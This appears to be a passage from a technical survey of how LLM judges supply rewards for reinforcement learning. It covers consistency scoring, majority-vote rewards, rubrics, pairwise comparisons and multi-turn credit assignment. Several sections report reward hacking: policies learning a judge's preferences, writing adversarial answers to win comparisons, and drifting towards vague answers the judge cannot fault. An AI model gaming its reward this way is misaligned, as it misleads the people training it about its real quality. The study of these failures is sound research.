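Line-to-line consistency compares each line after the first with everything the speaker said before:

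(1/(T − 1)) Σₜ₌₂ minᵢ﹤ₜ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

Taking the minimum gives a line a score of 0 if it conflicts with any earlier line. In practice, the judge reads the conversation so far and lists the conflicting lines, which takes far fewer calls than comparing every pair.

Q&A consistency tests beliefs that may not come up in the conversation. The judge writes K = 5 multiple-choice questions about the persona, each with a correct answer aₖ. After every turn t, the model answers them in character, giving âₜₖ, and the judge marks the answers:

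(1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

Here is the line-to-line score for a simulated student with four turns.

| Turn | Student's line | Conflicts with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I've never taken a chemistry class. | – | – |
| 2 | I learn best from examples. | Nothing | 1 |
| 3 | My chemistry teacher last year went too fast. | Turn 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Could you show me another example? | Nothing | 1 |

The total is 2 out of 3, or 2/3. It would still be 2/3 if turn 3 had contradicted turn 2 as well.

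To validate the judge, thirty people rated the consistency of lines from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted 4 or more as consistent. According to the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 73% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 between the judge and people and 0.30 among people. The main text gives lower figures for all four, including kappas of 0.40 and 0.06, without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But on Q&A consistency in casual conversation, the judge matched people only 49.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

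### Training the simulated patient

Most chatbot training holds the simulated user fixed and trains the chatbot. Abdulhai and colleagues did the reverse. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three roles:

- a chat partner with a detailed life story
- a student with one of 27 learning styles
- a patient with one of 100 conditions, such as anxiety or grief, written by GPT-4o-mini

The model first learned to imitate about 39,000 lines of existing dialogue, then trained with PPO, with each complete line treated as one action. The observation was the whole conversation so far, and the reward for each line was its prompt-to-line verdict. The researchers left the other two measures out of the reward. They considered prompt-to-line the closest match to human intuition, although line-to-line verdicts matched human judgments more often in their own table. Their better reason was that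 line-to-line scores were already mostly high, which left little to improve.

The table gives prompt-to-line scores in new conversations. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from a fixed set of lines labelled good or bad.

| Role | Before training | Imitation only | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
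| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The paper's abstract reports that inconsistency fell by over 55%. This seems to refer to the chat partner's consistency score, which rose by 58.5%. The student's score rose by 20.6% and the patient's by 37.6%. If inconsistency means the share of lines that the judge marked as contradicting the persona, it fell much further, by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. But imitation alone achieved nearly all of this reduction for the chat partner, so the evidence that reinforcement learning helps comes from the student and the patient.

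The judge that supplied the rewards also produced these scores, so some of the gain may come from learning the judge's preferences. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings supported the improvement, and the model's general ability to follow instructions barely changed. A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the trained patient only 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. The researchers did not rate the untrained patient in the same way, so it is unclear whether training made it more rigid. The reward created an incentive for rigidity, since a patient who gradually feels better may lose points for departing from the persona. The researchers acknowledge that their method may penalise such justified changes.

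In 2023, Ryan Shea and Zhou Yu used human labels to train dialogue models against contradictions. They trained offline, so the policy learned from a fixed collection of labelled dialogue and received no scores on new lines it wrote. Human labels are harder to exploit than a judge, because the policy cannot probe them for weaknesses. But a fixed set goes out of date as the policy changes, and the KTO results suggest that this problem is serious. KTO also trained offline, though with the judge's labels, and it left the student and the patient less consistent than before training.

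### Consistent and wrong

The main objection to all these measures is that a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase and negation checks. By their formulas, it passes seven of the ten checks. Two of the three it fails are the conditional checks, which were among the best guides to accuracy. A forecaster could pass all ten by inventing a detailed false future and answering every question from it with complete certainty.

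Something similar happened in the dialogues of Abdulhai and colleagues before training. A model playing Ethan, a brewery's sustainability coordinator who grew up in Wisconsin, introduced itself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest and then told stories about rescues. These lines were consistent with each other, so a line-to-line check would find little wrong. The prompt-to-line judge flagged the first two lines but passed the next three, even though they elaborated on the invented job. It scored each line without the surrounding conversation, and the later lines sounded like things an environmentalist might say. In longer conversations, two of the models became less faithful to their personas while their line-to-line scores rose. The researchers suspect this happened because out-of-character lines tend to agree with one another.

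The simplest consistency reward goes to whichever answer the policy gives most often when asked the same question several times. Suppose a policy answers a mathematics problem eight times, giving 12 five times and 15 three times, and the right answer is 15. With the GRPO formula, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.72 and each right one gets −1.21. Once the policy answers 12 every time, the rewards are all equal and can't correct the mistake. More generally, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single question, this reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

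The idea of rewarding a model for agreeing with itself predates these experiments. The forum post *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (ryan_greenblatt, 2021) proposed training a model on a copy's verdicts about whether its answers were truthful. It predicted that this would improve truthfulness only a little and would shift the model's style towards answers that looked truthful to the model.

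*From the Inside Out* (2026) describes later experiments that used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-7B on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The share of answers that matched the majority rose much faster than in training on the true answers, but the model did not become more accurate.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried the reward on several small models with 1,024 training problems. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved, though a general-purpose Qwen model with 3 billion parameters got better at science questions for a while. After 500 steps, its performance collapsed as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement. Rewarding the models for confidence in their own answers led to collapse in every setting. The researchers also replaced some of the correct answers in the answer keys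 with the model's own most common mistake. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, so errors in the reward do not by themselves explain the collapse.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation of why majority votes sometimes work so well. A training step combines many questions into one change to the policy's weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers at practical batch sizes. If the wrong votes in a batch push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel, while those of the correct votes add up.

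The researchers measured the cosine between the average update from majority votes and the average update from true answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposed. Across five models, the estimates were between 1.00 and 1.01. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still moved the policy towards the right answer on 82% of them.

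Next they corrupted the true labels in two ways. Flipping 20% of them at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right reduced it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by the same rule reduced it to −0.13, so training would have pushed the policy slightly in the wrong direction.

A consistency judge that misreads an occasional line makes scattered errors, which should largely cancel out. But a judge that cannot penalize vague answers makes the same error on every question, so the policy can learn to answer everything vaguely. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect majority votes to fail where a model has widespread misconceptions or trains repeatedly on the same questions.

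In their own short training runs, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers on a mathematics test by 23.7 percentage points after 20 steps, close to the 26.2 points gained by training with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts at each problem rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training with true answers. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more reliably. These results are compatible with the collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw after 500 steps, when their policy had trained on its 1,024 problems many times.

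### Adding a correctness reward

When correct answers are available, a consistency score can supplement them. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on multiple-choice exams in law and medicine. In a pilot that rewarded only the final choice, the share of responses containing logical fallacies rose from 7% to 31%. Often the reasoning supported one option but the model chose another.

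They therefore added a judge that read the reasoning without the final answer and listed the options it endorsed. The policy lost points if the list differed from its answer, or if the judge could not find a clear view on the options. The judge's task requires no knowledge of law or medicine, so a 7-billion-parameter model could do it without extra training. The policy also earned a reward for choosing exactly the right options.

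Averaged over the two subjects, consistency rose from 75.3% with the correctness reward alone to 91.8% with the full method, which also recombined easy questions into harder ones. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose from 51.4% to 58.9%. Average accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 61.3%, and accuracy in law fell slightly.

The law results put a number on the objection about being consistently wrong.

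| Of 2,114 law responses | Correctness reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and consistent | 951 | 1,150 |
| Correct but inconsistent | 285 | 42 |
| Wrong but consistent | 513 | 840 |
| Wrong and inconsistent | 365 | 82 |

With the consistency reward, the share of responses that were wrong but consistent grew from 24% to 40%. The share of consistent responses that were correct fell from 65% to 58%, so consistency became a weaker sign of correctness. The reasoning matched the answer more often, which helps readers follow how the model went wrong, but readers who took consistency as evidence of correctness would be misled more often.

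Lin and colleagues also saw the problem of vagueness. Their method begins with a stage, on 500 questions, that rewards the policy for discussing the options one at a time. Without this stage, and despite the correctness reward and the penalty for having no clear view, the policy drifted towards short, general remarks even on questions that needed detailed analysis. Such remarks gave the judge little to fault. With the stage included, general remarks became more common after it ended, but then levelled off.

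When there are no correct answers to check against, researchers have tried to make agreement among a model's own answers a safer reward. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several attempts. SCRL ignores majorities that look uncertain, and TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. CoVo, introduced in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, also looks at the reasoning and rewards responses whose intermediate steps steadily support their conclusion. It reportedly makes training more stable, but a conclusion can be false even when the steps steadily support it.

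Before reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions with full reasoning. The model, which had previously gained nothing from majority votes, then improved. It improved more when they had also trained it beforehand on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not help. This fits the view that agreement mainly brings out what a model can already do.

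Wilson and colleagues recommend drawing fresh, varied questions and taking votes from the current policy. Votes from a frozen copy of the starting model were nearly as accurate but produced much less of the useful update. For checks on probabilities, Paleka and colleagues suggest picking relations at random for each question, or training an adversary to find relations the policy is likely to violate. Either method would catch the forecaster that always answers 50%, but not the one whose answers describe a complete and consistent false future.

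## Choosing how the judge gives its score

Consistency checks catch only mistakes that produce contradictions. To reward other qualities, such as accuracy or usefulness, researchers need a judge to score the answer itself. They must decide what to show the judge, what verdict to ask for and how to turn the verdict into a number. Under GRPO, the scores must also differ within a group of answers, because the policy learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal.

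### With or without a reference answer

A judge scoring a chemistry answer has to know the chemistry unless it is given a reference answer, in which case it mostly has to tell whether the two answers agree.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much showing the judge a reference answer improves the trained model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 health questions and tested it on 1,000 others, all from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. When the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without a reference answer, the trained model scored 23.9%. When the judge also saw a reference answer, the model scored 31.7%. Training the model to imitate expert answers, without a judge, gave 20.4%.

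A judge given a reference answer may mark down good answers that differ from it. If the reference plan for a weekend in Lisbon is all museums, a good plan built around food could lose points. References therefore suit questions where good answers must contain the same facts.

### A score, a comparison or a ranking

Suppose the policy has written G answers to a prompt. The judge can score each answer separately, usually from 1 to 10, and the score becomes the reward. It can also compare the answers two at a time, as the judge of Tan and colleagues did, and the share of wins becomes the reward:

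rᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σⱼ yᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if the judge prefers answer i to answer j and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all the other answers. Or the judge can rank the whole group at once:

rᵢ = 1 − 2·posᵢ/(G − 1)

The best answer has position 0 and the worst has position G − 1, so five answers get 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.

Judges tend to use only a small part of a scoring scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained with GRPO, found that when the judge scored each answer separately, the scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which spreads the scores out again but also magnifies the judge's random errors. This division also cannot separate answers that received the same whole-number score.

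*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-14B with each format on 1,000 real user queries, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. Other models graded the results. Arena-Hard scores are percentages, and scores on the other two benchmarks are out of 10.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 | 7.31 | 7.95 |
| Separate scores | 48.4 | 7.93 | 8.12 |
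| Ranking | 49.4 | 7.33 | 8.24 |
| Pairwise win rate | 51.6 | 7.58 | 8.44 |
| Pairwise, cycles removed | 52.9 | 8.06 | 8.56 |

Comparisons beat separate scores on two of the three benchmarks, and on Arena-Hard separate scores left the model no better than before training.

The advantage of comparing answers over scoring them separately depends on the task. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The model trained on comparisons beat the original in 73.9% of match-ups, while the model trained on separate scores won 55.7%. On HealthBench, comparisons improved the model by 14.6% and separate scores by 13.4%. The researchers' explanation is that a judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without seeing another answer, but whether a story has a clear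 plot is a matter of degree.

Motwani and colleagues also expect comparisons to be harder to exploit, because the policy competes against its own answers, which improve as it does. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy trained with a pairwise judge learned to win comparisons by writing adversarial answers.

### When the verdicts go in a circle

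A judge that compares pairs can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If these are the only answers, each wins once and loses once, so all three get the same reward.

Liu and colleagues measure the problem by the share of groups that contain at least one such cycle. They call it the cycle incidence rate; the first version of their paper, *Taming the Judge*, called it the conflict detection rate. In groups of four answers, it ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They remove cycles as follows:

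1. The judge compares every pair of answers.
2. A program looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. An exact search is slow for large groups, so the program uses a shortcut that takes less than a millisecond for eight answers.
3. The program deletes the verdicts that contradict the ranking.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and the judge gets every comparison right except that it prefers D to A.

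| Answer | Wins minus losses | Advantage | After deleting "D beats A" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.87 | +2 | +1.10 |
| B | +1 | +0.87 | +1 | +0.55 |
| C | −1 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.55 |
| D | −1 | −0.87 | −2 | −1.10 |

One wrong verdict had tied A with B and C with D. Deleting it restores the order.

The method assumes that the verdict that doesn't fit is wrong. In simulations with random errors and groups of 8 to 12 answers, 85% of the deleted verdicts were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. The share was lower in smaller groups, at 76% for eight answers.

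Removing cycles during training raised the Arena-Hard score from 51.6 to 52.9, with a standard deviation of about 1 point across five runs. Deleting a random verdict from each cycle gave 51.6, no better than leaving the cycles in, and reversing a random verdict gave 51.0. With Qwen3-8B and a different algorithm, removing cycles raised the Arena-Hard score from 51.9 to 52.5, while the WritingBench score fell from 8.39 to 8.37. Small gains are to be expected, because removing cycles doesn't change the ranking in groups that have none.

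A judge with a low cycle rate can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle. When Liu and colleagues told the judge to declare a tie whenever it was unsure, cycles fell to 2.3% of groups, but accuracy was only 76.8%. The prompt that produced the most cycles, in 6.7% of groups, was also the most accurate, at 85.7%.

Some cycles may also be reasonable, because A might beat B on accuracy, B might beat C on clarity, and C might beat A on completeness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could delete sound verdicts in such cases.

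### How many calls each format takes

| Format | Calls for 8 answers | Calls per answer | Calls per answer, group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the whole group | 1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Separate scores | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Every answer against one member of the group, in both orders | 14 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Every pair, once | 28 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 | 7 | 15 |

Researchers often run each comparison in both orders because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Each call also takes more compute than scoring a single answer, since the judge has to read two. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a judge that scored each answer separately.

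*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the less compute-intensive option in the third row, which picks one answer at random and compares the others with it. *IRPM* (2026) also lists a knockout tournament, which needs roughly G log G comparisons. *IRPM* notes that the work that introduced comparison with a single answer never measured how much this method might reduce performance.

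The Beam developers compared each answer with a fixed answer from outside the group, which takes one judge call per answer. The judge chose one of five levels, from strongly worse to strongly better. For each prompt, the policy's answer always appeared in the same position, so any position bias affected the whole group equally and cancelled out.

### An overall impression or a rubric

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, distinguish three levels of detail. A holistic judge gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. For yes-or-no criteria, the usual reward is

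r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose someone asks what to do about a small burn from a hot pan. The rubric gives 5 points for advice to cool the burn under running water, 3 for advice to cover it with a clean dressing, and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

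| Answer | Cool it (5) | Cover it (3) | When to see a doctor (2) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 | +0.30 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | +1.19 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| D | No | No | Yes | 0.2 | −1.19 |

The mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.337. A scored 0.1 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.1/0.337, or +0.30. If the judge had accepted only answers that met all three criteria, B would have had an advantage of +1.5 and the others −0.5 each. Training would then have discouraged A as strongly as D, even though A gives the most important advice.

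Partial credit also reduces the number of groups in which every answer gets the same score. If each answer has probability p of passing a yes-or-no test, the chance that all G answers get the same result is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each answer to a hard prompt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight answers in a group fail 43% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from that group. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewards separate the answers in a group in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, where they trained a small model to rewrite search queries at the investment company Vanguard. A yes-or-no reward separated the answers in only 6.5% of groups, while a reward that combined a rubric with search results did so in 44%.

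A rubric can also penalise mistakes. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives bad behaviours negative weights and divides the summed score by the total of the positive weights. If recommending butter for the burn has a weight of −4, an answer that meets the first and third criteria but also recommends butter scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3. Gunjal and colleagues instead give points for avoiding each mistake. With the same weights, the two methods' scores differ only by a constant and a scale factor. GRPO removes both, so the advantages are identical.

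Scoring criteria separately, or adding more of them, doesn't always improve judging. Chen and colleagues describe evidence that a judge checking criteria one by one can overlook a large omission, and that a holistic judge with a detailed rubric does better on tasks where completeness matters. They also report that irrelevant criteria made judging worse on coding tasks.

### Rubrics written for each question

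In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both working from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers to each question and using GPT-4o-mini to judge them.

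The researchers turned the rubrics into rewards in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion and the weighted formula gave the reward. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall, with relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, over marks given without a rubric or reference. A generic rubric of four criteria, used for every question, did worse than the tailored ones.

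The smaller experiment on 3,500 health questions helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| A doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed grading against a reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 points. Rubrics written without the reference worked about as well as grading against it directly, and using the reference to write the rubric added about four points.

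In another comparison, weighting the criteria by importance did not improve the score. The full rubrics led to 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised this to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

HealthBench somewhat favours this method because it grades with rubrics and because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because its questions have fixed correct answers, and the improvement there was much smaller.

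### Changing the rubric during training

All four answers about the burn say when to see a doctor, so that criterion adds 0.2 to every score, and deleting it would not change any advantage. As a policy improves, more criteria in its rubric stop separating answers because every answer meets them.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a rubric criterion during training when every answer in a group gets full marks on it. A second model compares the answers and writes a new criterion about a remaining difference. The judge rescores the same answers before the policy updates. Criteria that every answer fails stay in the rubric, because the policy may still learn to meet them.

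Suppose the new criterion for the burn is a warning not to use ice, also worth 2 points, and only A and C include it. The scores become 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages become +0.56, +0.84, 0 and −1.40. C's advantage is no longer negative, and A's is closer to B's.

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts and graded them on twelve fixed measures, averaging over four runs.

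| Rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 63.66 |
| Fixed, one per request | 71.98 |
| Fixed, one per type of video | 72.81 |
| RARE, new criteria describe good qualities | 73.96 |
| RARE, new criteria describe flaws | 75.80 |

The main gain of 3.82 points is over the fixed rubrics written for each request. The shared rubrics did slightly better than those, so the gain over the best fixed rubric is about 3 points. The researchers also adapted two earlier methods of revising rubrics, which scored 71.61 and 70.37, below the fixed rubrics. Revising a rubric can therefore make it worse, perhaps because a revision can remove criteria that still separate the answers.

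Motwani and colleagues found that training on a single criterion improved overall story quality for about 100 steps. After that, overall quality fell while the score on that criterion kept rising. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones split the other half equally, so with four criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

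For stories, the schedule raised the win rate against the original model from 69.6% to 73.9%, a smaller gain than using comparisons gave. The schedule had a much larger effect on HealthBench questions whose criteria several doctors had validated, where even with separate scores it improved the model by 23.9%, compared with 7.5% for a fixed rubric. The order of the criteria was not critical, since three other orders gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0% on stories. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

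*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric-writing model alongside the policy. *EvoRS* (2026) notes that most such methods change the criteria but not how they combine the scores.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that every fixed, finite list of criteria completely misses some possible goal. They use it to argue for rubrics over single scores, but the proof applies to fixed rubrics too, since they are also lists of this kind. It also concerns the worst case, so it gives little indication of how much a particular rubric misses.

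### One verdict, an average or an expected score

A judge's verdict is partly random. Suppose that it would give one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. For another answer, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The most likely verdict is 7 for both, so the answers would usually tie if the judge always gave that verdict, even though it is more likely to give the first answer an 8.

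The expected score, which Lee and colleagues used as their reward, keeps this information:

s = Σₖ k·pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of score k. The two answers get 7.4 and 7.1. This method takes one call per answer, but the researchers need access to the judge's probabilities. It may also add little if the judge reasons in writing before it scores, because by then it has often settled on a number.

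Averaging several verdicts estimates the same quantity without using the probabilities, but each verdict requires its own call to the judge. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of verdicts. For the first answer, it is about 0.49 with one verdict and 0.12 with sixteen.

Probabilities worked less well in Beam than the five-level verdict on how much better one answer was. The raw values behind the judge's preference between two answers saturated during training, giving nearly the maximum reward for tiny or nonexistent differences in quality. For instance, if the judge is 99% sure that one answer is slightly better, a reward based on that probability treats a small improvement like a large one.

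Neither averages nor expected scores correct a steady bias. A judge that likes long answers will like them in all sixteen verdicts.

### Combining the judge with rules

A rule can offset a bias that researchers already know about. The Beam judge preferred longer answers, so the developers subtracted a penalty proportional to length:

r = s − λL

Here s is the judge's score, L is the length of the final answer and λ sets the size of the penalty. The right λ depends on the score format. If separate scores cover only a quarter of the range that comparisons cover, the same penalty is four times as large relative to their range.

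Bansal and colleagues combined a rule-based score with a rubric score:

R = a·R(search) + (1 − a)·R(rubric)

To build the rubric, experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, which the judge scores from 0 to 2. A program calculates the search score from how high the passages containing the answer appear in the results. It multiplies this score by two factors, one for keeping the question's words and names and one for being a clean, single-line query. Multiplying makes it harder for a garbled query to earn a high search score by luck. However, the factors have minimum values of 0.4 and 0.5, so a query that fails both checks still gets a fifth of its search score.

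The combined reward improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7%. The baseline was training with sparse rewards, not with the judge alone, so these gains do not show how much the rules added. Chen and colleagues describe a more direct comparison, in which using verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either type alone. Another system in their survey, RLR³, uses a program for each criterion that a program can check and a judge for the rest.

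## Setting up judge rewards over many turns

In tasks such as price negotiation, text games and multi-step tool use, a policy acts many times before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Researchers have to decide when the judge should give scores and how to use those scores to reward earlier actions. They also have to decide what to show the judge, because the transcript may not reveal everything that happened.

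### One score for the episode or one for each turn

An episode-level reward is a single score for everything the policy did. It suits tasks like negotiation, which succeed or fail as a whole, and it takes only one judge call. But GRPO gives every turn the same advantage, which *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) links to unstable training on long tasks. If an agent wanders through a castle for 30 turns and then wins with one move, each turn of wandering gets as much credit as the winning move. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) argues that turns without a real decision add noise to the update but no expected signal.

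A turn-level reward scores each turn separately. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how this works in TextWorld, a text-game environment. When the agent types "go south", the game describes a garden and returns a numerical reward. The training code assigns that reward to the token that marks the end of the agent's turn and gives every other token zero. A judge's score can replace the game's reward.

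Turn-level scores give the policy more to learn from, but they may reward activity rather than success, as even a game's own points can. *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of 25 classic text adventures, calls these points a weak measure of progress because designers often gave them for exploring, so it counts labelled checkpoints in the story instead.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, combined both kinds of reward to train models for conversations in which each speaker has a private goal. After each of the policy's turns, a judge writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship. Each quality's score is the share of its criteria that the turn meets, and a weighted average of the six gives the turn's score, Pₜ. The weights favour rapport early in the conversation and the goal in the middle. At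 the last turn, T, the judge also scores the outcome, O:

rₜ = 0.3Pₜ for t < T, and r_T = 0.3P_T + O

Since Pₜ can reach 1, the turn scores in a ten-turn conversation can add up to 3. If O is at most 1, that is three times the maximum outcome score. Because the turn scores are never negative, a policy could also gain reward by prolonging a conversation it could have finished, unless the training discounts later rewards enough.

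Training still raised goal achievement by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four small models and four benchmarks. On the main benchmark, Gemma-3-4B went from 30.5% to 52.3%. A Llama model that already scored 86.0% on another benchmark gained only 1.2 points. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.93 for whether a conversation reached its goal and 0.82 for single turns, so the turn scores were the less reliable part of the reward.

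### How credit reaches the early turns

The usual way to credit an early turn is to add up the rewards that follow it, counting later ones less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, at the first of five turns. This sum cannot tell a good opening from a poor one that later turns rescued. PPO's second network helps by predicting the total from each point in the conversation. If V is its prediction and s is the conversation so far, the surprise at turn t is

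δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the network predicts 0.3 before an apology and 0.6 after it. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the apology's surprise is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.24. If a later insult ruins the negotiation, the insult gets a negative surprise. A turn's advantage is its own surprise plus the surprises of later turns, weighted less the further away they are, so the insult also lowers the apology's advantage.

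Wang and colleagues compared PPO with a multi-turn version of GRPO, using the same rewards for both. PPO reached the goal 9.9 percentage points more often, but this comparison used only one trained model and one opponent.

The judge can also assign the credit itself, once it knows how the conversation ended. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, did this in SOTOPIA, a simulated social environment where two characters pursue private goals:

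1. GPT models played both characters in a set of conversations.
2. After each conversation, GPT-4o scored the outcome, G, and each utterance's contribution, Aₜ, from 0 to 1. The utterance's reward was G × Aₜ.
3. A reward model learned to predict these rewards from the conversation up to that utterance, because the ending is unknown when the policy is speaking.
4. Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO against the reward model, one utterance at a time.

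The table gives goal scores out of 10 on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios.

| How the utterances got credit | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 6.76 |
| Every utterance gets the full outcome score | 5.61 |
| One utterance gets all of it | 6.64 |
| The utterances divide it between them | 6.74 |
| Each utterance gets its own share, from 0 to 100% | 7.21 |
| The same, averaged with scores for relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

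Giving every utterance the same credit left the model worse than imitation alone. Letting the judge see the whole conversation mattered as much as the detail of its scores. When GPT-4o labelled each utterance without seeing the rest, the full method scored only 6.69.

GPT-4o produced both these goal scores and the training labels. Human raters gave the goal-only model 5.80 and the full method 5.89, so they saw little of the improvement in the last row. The full method beat SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method, by 0.97 points in GPT-4o's scores and 0.48 in the human ratings. Yu and colleagues cite the human ratings as evidence against reward hacking. The ratings support a real gain over SOTOPIA-π, but it is about half as large as the gain in GPT-4o's scores.

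A judge can also influence which parts of an episode get credit without setting the reward. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the environment gives a verifiable reward at the end of each episode. A judge compares successful and failed episodes to find the stretch that may have decided the outcome, and the policy's words in that stretch can get extra credit. A mistaken judge would then misplace some credit but could not make a failed episode count as a success.

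### Text games, from harm labels to judges

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, brought large-scale labeling of harmful actions to text games. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes. Each scene offers several actions, with labels for harms such as deception, killing and power-seeking. The paper reports that experts supplied the reference labels.

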